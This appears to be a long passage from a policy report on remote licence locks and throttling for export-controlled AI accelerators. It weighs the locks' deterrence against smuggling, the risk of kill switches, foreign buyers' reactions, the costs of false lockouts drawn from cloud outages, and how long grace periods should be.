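Only the firmware design could be added to chips already in use. It needs firmware verification, protection against reinstalling old versions, and memory the owner can't easily rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest the H100 has all three, although Petrie could not tell how much of the secure memory was free.

The owner would still have to install the update. Governments could compel this, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. Those measures would have little influence on someone who already holds smuggled chips and has no warranty to lose. An update would mostly reach chips whose owners were already complying, and it would protect against those chips being diverted later. New chips could ship with the lock installed.

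The embedded design requires new chips, which typically take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace old ones. Petrie presents the firmware version as a stopgap that could use the same licences as the later hardware, so regulators could set up their side of the system before that hardware is ready.

Neither paper reports a prototype. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. He thought the work would be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, because the lock would not have to recognize what a chip was computing. These are rough guesses made without access to the firmware. A rudimentary version of location verification, by contrast, has already worked on H100s.

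### What the deterrence rests on

A lockout deters smuggling only if buyers expect it to work. That depends first on the firmware. The chip must run only approved versions, and those versions must not contain serious flaws. An attacker can exploit a faulty release indefinitely on any chip whose owner has not updated it, so Petrie wants outside experts to test each release and chipmakers to pay people who report bugs.

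The lockout also depends on secret keys. Anyone who held the regulator's key could issue valid licences, and anyone who held the maker's key could approve altered firmware. The embedded design stores only public keys in its main type of block, so there is no licensing secret on the chip to extract. But if renewal depends on a location check-in, the chip still needs a private key to sign the landmark's challenge. Any weakness in the location check therefore weakens the lockout, because a diverted chip that still passes the check will keep receiving licences.

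Finally, the lock has to resist physical tampering. Petrie accepts that the firmware version is vulnerable to hardware attacks but expects them to be expensive and unreliable across thousands of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* treats tamper resistance against well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as an open research problem. The embedded design is meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a covert project with a budget of about $1 billion, so a laboratory that unlocked ten chips after months of work would not have defeated it.

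An imperfect lock could still make smuggling unprofitable by lowering the price of smuggled chips. For example, a reseller might buy servers for $1 million and sell them in China for $1.5 million. If buyers expected a third of the servers to lock permanently soon after arrival, they would pay no more than about $1 million, leaving the reseller no profit. The lower price would deter even a shell company that would dissolve before paying a fine.

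### Foster's two proposals

Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, wanted a lock from the start. A former particle physicist, he had designed several chips himself. In early May 2025 he was planning a bill that would give Commerce six months to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing them from booting if they were not properly licensed under the export controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Foster acknowledged that the boot block would be harder to build but thought it was time to discuss the details with chipmakers.

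Ten days later, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) said the bill would require location verification and did not mention a boot block. The June 2026 text moved further from a lock by adding a clause saying Congress was not directing Commerce to require a kill switch.

Foster returned to the idea in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would propose stricter legislation requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs and a licence check before a chip could connect. Infobae, an Argentine news outlet, contrasted this with the Chip Security Act, which would reveal where chips are but would not disable those found in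 the wrong place.

If "connect" means joining a network of other chips, a chip that can't connect loses most of its value for training large AI models but might still do smaller jobs, whereas one that can't boot does nothing. A check at startup works fairly well against smuggling, because smugglers have to switch servers off to move them. Unlike Petrie's meter, though, it would not stop a chip that was already running when its owner lost authorization.

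Foster's party will control both chambers from January, which improves the odds of a hearing. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. The bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and he personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang in November.

### Could somebody switch off every chip at once?

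In an August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which has long opposed encryption backdoors, made a similar argument against the Chip Security Act and specifically criticized offline licensing. It warned that attackers could disable large numbers of American chips at once, and that people could die if those chips ran medical or safety systems without a backup.

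The parking-brake comparison doesn't quite fit an expiring licence, because the regulator cannot stop a chip that still has some allowance. But an attacker could still eventually shut down every chip that depended on the licensing service by disabling the service for long enough or destroying its signing keys. If the keys were built permanently into the silicon, as in the embedded design, the owners could not install replacements. Petrie acknowledges that losing all the authorization keys would disable the chips permanently.

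Nvidia's statement also lists uses of its GPUs, including MRI scanners, air-traffic radar systems, self-driving cars and casino machines. A lock limited to export-controlled data-center accelerators would not affect most of these. But a hospital that relied on a cloud service running on such accelerators would be exposed, so the Center's concern about backups still applies.

Both critics cite the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison gives good reason to be wary of official assurances and to expect distrust from buyers. It is less relevant to shutdowns, because the Clipper Chip was designed to let the government read messages, and a licence lock does not need to read anything.

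Petrie replies that licences should last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection. In an emergency, the authorizer could send licences by satellite or on a physical storage device. Petrie also recommends keeping the keys in secure hardware, with encrypted backups in several places. Different batches of chips should use different keys, which would limit the damage if a key were stolen. Licences could also require signatures from several independent parties.

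Only the last of these addresses deliberate misuse by a government. A regulator can shut down an ally's data centers during a trade dispute by declining to renew their licences, and computer security cannot prevent that. The 2024 paper even presents the power to withhold licences broadly as a benefit if a dangerous AI capability emerged.

Suppose *n* parties each hold a key and a valid licence needs *k* signatures. A thief would have to steal *k* keys to forge a licence. Renewals would stop if *n* − *k* + 1 parties refused to sign or lost their keys. If there are three parties and all must sign, forgery takes three stolen keys, but any one party can shut the chips down. If only two of the three must sign, forgery takes two stolen keys and a shutdown takes two parties.

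A two-of-three rule would protect a foreign buyer if its own government and a neutral body held two of the keys. But those two could then license a chip that Washington wanted to disable, and the Commerce Department seems unlikely to agree to that for an export control. If the department kept a veto, buyers would have to trust it not to use that veto against them.

### Would foreign buyers accept it?

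China objected to chip locks before anyone had imposed one. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to Chinese customers. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator claimed that US experts had described Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. In a statement to the Associated Press carried by Fortune (2025), Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors through which anyone could control them.

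The episode shows that proposals in Congress can cause trouble for a seller even when its product has no lock. It is weaker evidence of how buyers elsewhere would react, because China is the main target of the controls and has its own reasons to discourage reliance on American chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law predicts that other countries may turn to alternative suppliers, including Chinese ones, and Transformer describes a similar worry about tracking alone. Neither estimates how many sales would be lost. The fear is still reasonable, because a government planning a national data center would want to know who could stop it from working.

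The designers reply that a lock might let some buyers get chips they otherwise could not. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that if chips stopped working in prohibited countries, the United States would have less reason to restrict sales to third countries that smugglers operate through. This argument became more important in practice in November 2026, when BIS began requiring export licenses for Malaysia and several other countries. A Malaysian company whose application would otherwise fail might well accept a lock to get approval. A company that can already buy the same chips without a lock would want something in return, such as a faster decision or a lower price.

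## What does throttling a lapsed chip achieve?

A foreign buyer who refuses a chip that Washington could switch off might accept one that only slows down. Throttling lets an honest operator with a broken connection keep some computing power, but it lets a smuggler do the same. How much they keep depends on what the chip restricts, by how much, and how soon after a missed check-in, and existing proposals specify almost none of these details.

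### Who has proposed it?

Most proposals mention throttling only briefly, as an alternative to a shutdown. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want governments to be able to pause large AI training runs. They describe "automatic shutdowns or severe slowdowns" for chips that use up their licensed amount of computing. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had moved to a prohibited country. They don't say how slow a severe slowdown is, and the firmware design they cite for the shutdown or slowdown (Petrie, 2024) halts the chip instead of slowing it.

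An unsigned outline that builds on IAPS's work suggests that chips could slow down or deactivate after failed location checks, once engineers have thoroughly validated the system's accuracy and security. It does not specify how much the chips would slow down, on what timetable, or which resource would be cut. AI Frontiers raises the similar idea of limiting chips in unauthorized locations, but warns that doing so securely may require more extensive changes to the chips.

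Following work by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes "throttling actions" that take effect when a chip has no valid licence. An action could reduce or remove one capability, such as memory transfers, or all of them at once. Here too, whoever writes the rules chooses the level of throttling.

The original Chip Security Act bill would have required the Commerce Department to study ways of modifying smuggled chips, but the drafters later removed that requirement. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both took it to include throttling, and the Center objected. Some of the bill's supporters also distanced themselves from the idea. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defends location-checking software partly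 on the grounds that it could not alter a chip's performance.

### What could the chip cut?

The simplest option is to lower the clock speed, because GPUs normally already have circuitry for varying it. A slower clock affects almost every kind of work, while the other options are more selective.

| What the chip cuts | Large training runs | Inference (running a finished model) | Small jobs on one chip |
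|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Slower | Slower | Slower |
| Memory bandwidth | Slower where the work waits for data | Writing answers suffers most | Depends on the job |
| Links between chips | Suffer most | Little effect if the model fits on one chip | No effect |
| Number of chips that may work together | Impossible above the cap | Little effect if each copy of the model fits under the cap | No effect |

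The best figures for a single chip come from a simulation in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026), which studies ways to slow down a dangerous AI model rather than a smuggled chip. The simulated chip, an Nvidia A100, ran typical language-model calculations and was tested separately on two phases of inference. In prefill, the model processes the user's prompt, and in decode, it writes the answer piece by piece.

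Prefill and decode responded very differently. Cutting the memory's clock to an eighth of its normal speed reduced decode performance by 68%. Shrinking the L2 cache, which stores frequently used data on the chip, to an eighth of its normal size reduced prefill performance by up to 80% but barely affected decode. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond reduced decode performance by 80% but barely affected prefill.

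A rule that limits a chip to "30% speed" therefore has to specify the workload. A chip with its memory clock cut to an eighth of normal would still generate answers at about 32% of its usual rate. If a lapse shrank only the cache, a smuggler could use the throttled chips to generate answers and process the prompts on other hardware. Cutting the main clock is cruder but harder to work around. A regulator could also cut several resources together, and Ma and Forzani found a few combinations that slow the chip more than the individual cuts would suggest.

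Their preferred cuts all involve on-chip memory and need new circuits, though these would use fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements. Designers could add them cheaply to new chips, but not to smuggled chips already in China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a possible shortcut from RAND's research. The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, so a designer could add logic that enforces a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip but the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

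### Cutting the links between chips

Large training runs depend on fast links between chips. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then combine their results before starting the next step. Suppose each step takes 1 second of computing and 0.2 seconds of exchanging results. If a lapse cuts the links to a tenth of their speed, the exchange takes 2 seconds and the step takes 3 seconds instead of 1.2. The cluster then runs at 40% of its former speed, although every chip still computes at full speed.

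Limiting communication between chips does not slow a chip working alone, because it has no data to exchange with others. This is attractive if the main worry is a large Chinese training cluster, and it spares a university lab that uses one server. But smugglers also move chips in small batches, and the limit would hardly affect a buyer who wants to run models that fit on a single chip.

Limiting the number of chips that can work together has a similar effect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes two versions. In one, the maker assembles a fixed group of chips that can communicate quickly only with each other. In the other, each chip verifies the identity of the chips it works with and enforces a cap on their number, which a regulator can change. The adjustable cap suits lapses better because it could fall from 10,000 chips to eight after a missed check-in and rise again after a successful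 one. A fixed group also makes it harder to replace broken chips.

Evaders can get around both. They could send data between chips through the servers' ordinary processors, though this would be slower. They could also divide a run among several small clusters and tamper with just a few chips so that those can carry combined results between the clusters, which is much cheaper than tampering with every chip.

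Better training methods may be a bigger problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 research in which Google DeepMind trained models across distant chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and got comparable results. If the evader in the example exchanged a hundredth as much data, the exchange would take 0.02 seconds even over the throttled links, and the cluster would lose almost no time. Throttling only the links could become obsolete within the chips' lifetime.

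### A stepped schedule

No proposal sets a timetable, so the one here is an illustration. A lapsed chip runs at full speed for seven days, at 70% until day 30, and at 30% after that until it completes a check-in. The example assumes that throttling slows all work equally.

| Days since the lapse | Speed | Work done, in full-speed days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 100% | 7 |
| 8 to 30 | 70% | 16.1 |
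| 31 to 90 | 30% | 18 |
| Total | | 41.1 |

A diverted chip that ran continuously would do 41.1 days' worth of work in 90 days, or about 46% of its unthrottled output. It would do more than half of that work in the first 30 days. Throttling straight to 30% of full speed on day 8 would reduce the total to 31.9 days, while keeping the middle step but ending at 10% would reduce it to 29.1 days.

A smuggler can lose computing time while a chip is being shipped. If the chip spends its first 21 days switched off in transit and its clock keeps running, it has only nine days left at 70% when it arrives, and the 90-day total falls to 24.3. If the clock runs only while the chip is switched on, shipping uses up none of the schedule.

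Over a full year, the throttled chip would do as much work as it would in about 124 days at full speed. At the assumed price of $3 an hour, 10,000 diverted chips would provide about $89 million worth of computing, compared with $263 million if their missed check-ins were only reported. The lockout with one spare licence would leave the buyer with about $5.6 million worth.

The schedule is fairly mild for an honest operator. If a site takes 14 days to restore its connection, its chips run normally for the first week and at 70% for the second, so they lose the equivalent of 2.1 days of work. With a lockout on day 8, they would lose seven days.

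### What does 30% speed cost an evader?

If lapsed chips run at 30% speed, an evader needs about 3.3 times as many for the same output (1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.33). To match 3,000 normal chips, it would have to smuggle 10,000 throttled ones and the servers to hold them, and would need the space and cooling to run them. Each additional shipment also gives investigators another chance to detect the smuggling.

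The power bill would probably rise too, though by less than 3.3 times. Suppose a chip and its share of the server draw 1,000 watts at full speed, of which 300 watts stay constant at any speed. At 30% speed, the total might fall to 510 watts. The evader would need 3.33 of these slower chips to replace one normal chip, and together they would draw 1,700 watts, or 70% more power for the same work. Running them at a lower voltage would reduce the increase.

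For a reseller, the effect on price matters more. The servers in the earlier example cost the reseller $1 million and sell in China for $1.5 million. If buyers knew about the throttling schedule and paid in proportion to the first year's work, that price would fall to about $510,000. A military laboratory with no other source of advanced chips might still pay a high price for slow ones, so throttling should deter commercial smuggling better than it deters a determined government.

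The price falls only if buyers expect the throttle to be as hard to remove as a lockout.

### One slow server can slow 10,000 chips

Throttling is gentler than a lockout when a whole site lapses together, but it can be harsher when one server lapses by itself. This is because large training runs are usually synchronous, so every chip waits for the slowest one before starting the next step.

Suppose a job is divided equally among 1,250 servers with 10,000 chips in total, and each step takes one second. If one server slows to 70% speed, it takes 1.43 seconds to finish its share, and the other 1,249 servers wait. The whole job then runs at 70% speed, which wastes $216,000 of computing a day at the assumed price. If the server slows to 30% speed, the waste is $504,000 a day.

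The operator can end the slowdown by removing the server. The run then restarts from its last saved copy, either with a spare server or with eight fewer chips, which loses $576 worth of computing a day. Locking the server would have forced the same restart immediately, because the run cannot continue without that server's results. For this kind of job, a lockout may therefore cost less than a slowdown that nobody notices for a day.

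Even a site-wide outage can slow chips at different times. If they check in weekly on different days, some will have last checked in just before the cable broke and others almost a week earlier. The first chips to reach the 70% step would hold back all the others. Having every chip in a cluster check in at about the same time would avoid most of this.

Throttling disrupts inference less than training, because servers running separate copies of a model don't wait for each other and the operator can send fewer requests to a slow one. Customers might wait longer at busy times. A system with strict deadlines could still fail if its answers came too late, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's concern about safety-critical users without backups applies to deep throttling as well as to kill switches.

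### Is a slowdown a useful warning?

Throttling a lapsed chip can plausibly get its operator's attention while leaving the chip usable. An operator may ignore emails about failed check-ins for weeks, but a 30% drop in speed is harder to ignore. Ma and Forzani favor throttling over shutdown because the response can match the uncertainty of the threat. The same reasoning applies to chips that miss check-ins, most of which probably do so for innocent reasons.

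An engineer can't tell from slowness alone that a chip has been throttled, because an overheating chip, a bad cable or a software update could also slow a training run. In a synchronous job, one slow chip makes every chip take longer on each step, so the source is harder to find. A team could spend days inspecting the cooling and the network before considering a missed check-in.

The solution is to send an explicit alert before the first cut. It should identify the chip and give the time of its last successful check-in, the reason the latest attempt failed, the chip's current speed limit and the date of the next reduction. The chip should pass this information to the monitoring software on its own server, because an email from the verification service may not arrive if the site's connection is down. The software that assigns jobs to servers should also receive the alert, so that it can move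 work off a lapsed server before day 8. There is little reason to hide this information from smugglers, because they already know why their chips are missing check-ins.

Operators that run large training jobs could also be allowed to choose a full stop instead of a slowdown. A regulator would have no obvious reason to object, since a diverted chip that stops is worth less to a smuggler than one running at 70% of full speed.

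## What would a false lockout cost a data center?

A false lockout stops a chip that is where it should be. Locking the whole example cluster of 10,000 accelerators, at $3 an hour each, would waste $30,000 an hour. The cost depends mainly on how many chips lock at once and for how long, both of which depend on what interrupted the check-ins. A fault can affect one chip, one building, a region, or everyone who relies on the same verification service.

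### From one chip to a whole region

At the replacement rate Avellar and Grunewald report, the operator of a 10,000-chip cluster would replace about 45 chips a year. A lockout could stop a replacement chip from working if technicians install it before anyone registers it with the verification service.

A network failure can take a whole data center offline. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), from the Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, reports that network problems are the most common cause of IT service outages. Among operators with serious network outages, 41% named configuration or change-management failures as a common cause, and 25% named broken lines. On November 13, 2026, the routine replacement of a router at the US aviation regulator led to the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years, according to CityNews' *The Outage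 Flu of 2026* (2026).

A training run can often continue without an internet connection, because the chips and the data are in the same building. A lockout triggered by a network outage would stop training that could otherwise have continued. A data center that serves outside users can't reach them during an outage, so a lockout adds to the damage only if the chips are still locked when the connection returns.

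Cable cuts can slow check-ins without blocking them. On September 6, 2025, damage to several undersea cables in the Red Sea caused internet problems in India, Pakistan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Techzine's *Red Sea network cable snag causes Azure delays* (2025). Microsoft rerouted traffic on Azure, its cloud service, so customers stayed connected. Later that day Microsoft said it no longer detected problems, according to Barton's *Microsoft Says Azure Service Fine After Red Sea Cables Cut* (2025). The following evening, however, it still expected some traffic to be slower than usual, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025).

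Slower traffic is only a nuisance for most customers, but it can make a chip fail a location check, which uses delay to estimate distance. Each extra 10 ms on the round trip adds 1,000 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark. After a cable cut, a chip in Mumbai that checks in with a landmark in Europe could answer every challenge and still fail because its replies take a longer route. A cut could therefore make a whole region's chips lapse without disconnecting any of them. Landmarks in the same country as the chips would avoid most of these failures.

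Physical repairs also take time. Donnellan and colleagues found that damaged fiber and subsea cables caused more than twice as many publicly reported outages in 2025 as their long-term average. This increase partly explains why the share of outages lasting over 48 hours has risen two years in a row.

### When the verification service fails

The most serious accident is a fault in the verification service, because it can lock every customer's chips at the same time. An operator whose building loses its connection can move urgent work to another site or rent chips from a competitor. Neither option helps during a service fault if those chips check in with the same service, because they will lock too. If one service covered a million chips, a 15-hour lockout would waste $45 million of computing, and customers would have nowhere to rent an unlocked chip of the same kind.

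Nvidia's service is only months old, so the better evidence comes from other systems that many customers share. The table below draws on four accounts. Two are the companies' own incident reports, AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) and Prince's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025). Prince is the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. The other two are a status page, Cisco's *[Secure Access] Global, App Portal Certificate Expired* (2026), and a press account of Microsoft's findings, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

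| Failure | Cause | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Two automated updates collided and erased a database's internet address | About 14.5 hours | One US region, plus some functions elsewhere that relied on it |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A database change doubled the size of a file sent to every machine | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 for everything | The company's whole network |
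| Cisco Secure Access, March 2026 | An expired certificate | At least 1 hour 40 minutes | Logins to one portal, worldwide |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | A dormant software defect, extra traffic and missing server capacity | Almost 24 hours | 74 countries and territories |

The AWS failure most closely resembles what might happen with chip licences. An AWS management system holds a lease on each physical server and checks in with it every few minutes. Those check-ins needed the database whose address had disappeared, so the leases began to expire. Customers' running servers carried on normally, because an expired lease only blocked changes such as launching new ones. Under a hard lockout with no spare licences, the running servers would have stopped as well.

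AWS took longer to renew the leases than to fix the original fault. Engineers restored the database's address after just over two and a half hours. So many servers then needed new leases that requests timed out before the system could complete them, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this and needed another three hours to renew every lease. Some data-warehouse clusters stayed down for more than a day because their credentials had expired and the automatic process for replacing their servers had stalled.

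The Cloudflare outage shows how quickly one bad update can spread. Cloudflare sends its machines a new file every few minutes to help them recognize new malicious bots. When the file exceeded a size limit, the software that read it crashed. Most people who tried to log in through Cloudflare's access-control product could not, but those already logged in were unaffected. A chip that still held a valid licence would be like the users who were already logged in. Less than three weeks later, another failure hit 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025).

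Expired certificates are a more ordinary risk. A certificate is a signed file that confirms a machine's identity until a set date. If nobody renews it, other machines won't connect to that machine, even though nothing has broken. In a survey by DigiCert (2026), more than a third of organizations had suffered an outage from an expired certificate in the past year. DigiCert sells certificate management, so it has an interest in that result. In a well-known case from December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off tens of millions of O2 and SoftBank phone customers in Britain and Japan. SoftBank's outage lasted about five hours and O2's most of a day, according to ManageEngine, a software vendor.

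A certificate inside the device could be harder to replace. Sectigo's *Company Outages Infographic 2026* (2026), from another certificate seller, lists a failure of Google's Chromecast video players, which became unusable when a ten-year certificate issued in 2015 expired. An accelerator with an expired certificate would fail its check-ins even with a good connection, and its owner might be unable to replace the certificate while the chip was locked.

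Losing the signing key could make a lockout permanent. None of the incidents above went that far, but mistakes with keys happen. The Stack's *Microsoft 365 outage* describes an automated system that replaced a key by accident. The management system of Microsoft's US government cloud then couldn't fetch the rules it used to decide who had access.

A tracker cited in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) recorded 62 major outages at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January 2020 and November 10, 2026. That is about two a year for each company, although some affected only one region. Donnellan and colleagues found that 55% of publicly reported outages ended within 12 hours, but they caution that their sample leans toward large failures that made the news. Even if a chipmaker or government agency ran a verification service as reliably as these companies run their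 clouds, it should probably plan for an outage of more than 12 hours at some point in a chip's life.

### The bill for 15 hours

Suppose the verification service fails for 15 hours, about as long as the AWS disruption, and the chips have no spare licences. The forgone computing is worth

10,000 × $3 × 15 = $450,000.

Losing 15 hours in a 30-day month (720 hours) lowers the cluster's availability that month to about 97.9%. A promise of 99.9% availability allows 43 minutes of downtime a month, so one such lockout would use up nearly 21 months' allowance.

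Training runs also lose any progress since the last checkpoint, or saved copy, and engineers need time to restart the machines and reload the checkpoint.

Published failure data suggest that this extra loss is usually small. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during 54 days of training on as many as 16,384 H100s. The run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so it lost less than 130 hours, or under 17 minutes per interruption on average. The same loss would cost the example cluster at most about $8,300.

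ByteDance did better on a somewhat smaller run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training. The other 3% was about 65 hours, so a single 15-hour lockout would have increased the lost time by almost a quarter.

These teams had a lot of practice replacing a few machines at a time. Restarting 10,000 chips after a lockout could take longer, because some servers may not restart properly. If the run had last saved half an hour before the lockout and needed 90 minutes to restart, the cluster would lose a total of 17 hours, worth $510,000. The lockout itself would still account for nearly nine-tenths of that loss.

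If only one chip locks, interrupting the whole run could cost more than a hundred times as much as that chip's idle time, which costs $72 a day. An advance alert, like the one suggested for throttled chips, would let the software save a checkpoint just before the lockout.

Some owners of training sites already accept a fair amount of downtime. According to Donnellan and colleagues, developers built some large sites quickly and with relatively low resilience, much like cryptocurrency mines, though more recent sites tend to be more resilient. A lab that loses 15 hours of a three-month training run finishes its model late and wastes half a million dollars, but its existing customers may never notice.

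### Inference, and uses where a stop is dangerous

If a false lockout stops inference, users lose service at once. A failure at Microsoft resembled a false lockout on a small scale. On September 29, 2026, some customers of its Azure OpenAI service in Sweden got errors and slow responses for about six hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). A surge of traffic had used up the network connections of a supporting service. Each server running that service had to reach a database to pass an automatic health check. The database was healthy, but servers that couldn't reach it restarted, which left fewer to handle the load. Service recovered after engineers changed the check so that it no longer needed a remote connection.

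An inference provider can often send requests to another region when one fails. This protects users from a local lockout if the other region has spare capacity, but it doesn't protect them from a failure of a verification service that both regions use.

The $3 hourly price understates the harm when people depend on the answers. Hospitals could use AI to flag strokes on brain scans or to watch for patients whose condition is getting worse, and emergency services could use it to translate calls. A lockout mid-shift would be dangerous if staff had no other way to do the work. The November 2026 Microsoft outage mostly affected email, not accelerators, but it shows how a fault in an office system can affect public services. According to Financial Express, British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, and a pharmacy association warned that prescriptions might be late. Regulators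 could require operators to register such uses in advance, so that a missed check-in on those chips leads to a phone call instead of a lockout.

### Who would pay?

Cloud contracts typically compensate customers for downtime with bill credits. *Microsoft 365 down* (2026), by the email-server software vendor Messageware, warns IT teams not to mistake these credits for protection against the risk, and cites a 25% credit under Microsoft 365's 99.9% availability promise.

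If the owner of the example cluster rents it out on similar terms, the monthly bill for 10,000 chips is $21.6 million. A 25% credit would be $5.4 million, twelve times the value of the computing that customers missed. The owner would bear that loss even though the fault was in somebody else's verification service. A customer whose business lost $20 million would still get only the credit. A company that runs its own chips would have nobody to claim a credit from.

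The data center's owner might try to avoid paying customers for a false lockout. Service contracts often exclude events outside the owner's control, and a failed government server seems to qualify. Customers could reply that the owner chose chips that can lock. The owner could then try to recover its losses from the chipmaker or from whoever ran the verification service, but a chipmaker would probably disclaim such losses in its sales terms, and suing a government agency is difficult. Rules that require lockouts should settle in advance who pays for false ones. An organization that pays nothing when its verification service fails has less reason to spend money on keeping the service running.

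Insurance would cover part of the gap. Donnellan and colleagues found that 18% of organizations insure against outages at cloud providers. Financial Express cites an estimate that the November Microsoft outage caused $300 million to $500 million in insured losses. Insurers can cover a fire at one data center cheaply because few of their customers have a fire on the same day. A verification failure would bring claims from all of them at once, so insurers might charge a lot to cover it or refuse to.

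### Backups, spare licences and overrides

The obvious remedy is to have more than one verification service and let a chip renew with any of them. If two services are each down for 15 hours a year and their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for only about a minute and a half a year.

It is hard to make backup systems independent, as Microsoft found in November 2026. It keeps two separate gateway systems so that one can take over from the other, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). About 15 hours before the outage, Teams chat traffic moved from one gateway to the other, as designed. The extra load helped trigger a defect that had been dormant since July, and within two hours more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) adds that recovering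 each server took engineers five steps, including two restarts.

Backup verification services should therefore run different software, install updates on different days and hold certificates with different expiry dates. Each needs enough capacity to serve every chip if the others fail. But a smuggler needs to fool only the weakest service, so all of them would have to meet the same security standard.

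Local relays would help when long-distance connections fail. A relay is a server in or near the data center that stores signed licences and passes them to the chips. It can't sign licences itself, so a thief who steals it gets only the stored ones, each of which works on only one chip. A relay also can't replace a landmark, because location checks need delays measured from a trusted place. A landmark in the same city could keep timing the chips during a cable cut and send its signed results to the verification service later.

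Spare licences are the simplest protection against a failed service. If each chip had already held one week-long spare when the trouble began, none of the failures in the table would have stopped an accelerator. Microsoft's network gateways have a similar safeguard. Some of them couldn't fetch their settings on September 30, 2026, and after about 30 minutes of failed attempts they reconnected using the last good copy stored on the machine. The drawback is that a spare, like any other delay before a lockout, also gives a smuggler more running time.

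Spares don't prevent a rush for renewals after an outage. If a service can process licences at *c* times the normal rate, it needs *D*/(*c* − 1) hours to clear the backlog from an outage of *D* hours. After a 15-hour outage, that means another 15 hours at twice the normal rate, or just under four at five times the rate. The service should first renew licences for the chips with the least time left and make the others wait before they retry, or it could get stuck as the AWS leasing system did.

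Operators need an emergency override for longer outages. The data center could keep a signed code for each chip in a safe, each allowing 72 hours of work without a check-in. The chips would have to check the codes without contacting the verification service, because the codes must work while it is down. Each chip would record using its code, and the operator would have to explain the emergency to an auditor before getting a new one. At $3 per chip per hour, a stolen code is worth $216 to a smuggler, or about $2.2 million across 10,000 chips. That is enough to justify an inspection whenever a site uses its codes while the verification service is working normally.

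## How long should the grace period be?

A longer grace period covers more outages at honest operators, but it also lets a diverted chip run at full speed for longer. For 10,000 chips at the assumed price of $3 an hour, one more day of grace can save an honest operator $720,000 worth of computing in a long outage, or give a smuggler the same amount. The right length depends on how often long outages happen and how many chips smugglers divert. Nobody has good figures for either, so the numbers in this comparison are illustrative.

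Published proposals give little guidance on the length of a grace period. The House amendment leaves the "reasonable time" for repairs to Commerce's final rule. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS request location checks periodically, but they don't give an interval. Petrie comes closest to proposing a length, suggesting in a 2025 paper that licences should last for days. The same paper uses daily and monthly licences to estimate how much memory the locks would need, and the example licence in Petrie's 2024 paper lasts about a week.

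A licence's length differs from a grace period because the licence starts running when the chip loads it, not when a check-in fails. If a week-long licence has two days left when a network cable breaks, the operator has two days to fix the cable, unless the chip holds a spare licence.

The unsigned outline that builds on IAPS's work gives a reason to make the grace period at least about a day. It proposes flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days. It also notes that most denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with junk traffic, last only hours. With a one-hour grace period, such an attack on the verification service could lock every chip that uses it.

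### The expected loss from ordinary outages

Suppose a site has λ outages a year, with an average length of μ, and its chips lock once an outage has lasted longer than the grace period G and unlock as soon as the connection returns. An outage shorter than G doesn't lock the chips, and a longer one locks them for its length minus G.

The simplest assumption is that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones become steadily rarer. The chance that an outage outlasts the grace period is then e^(−G/μ). This distribution also has a convenient property: however long an outage has already lasted, it will last another μ on average. The expected loss per outage is therefore μ × e^(−G/μ), and the expected loss per year is

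λμe^(−G/μ).

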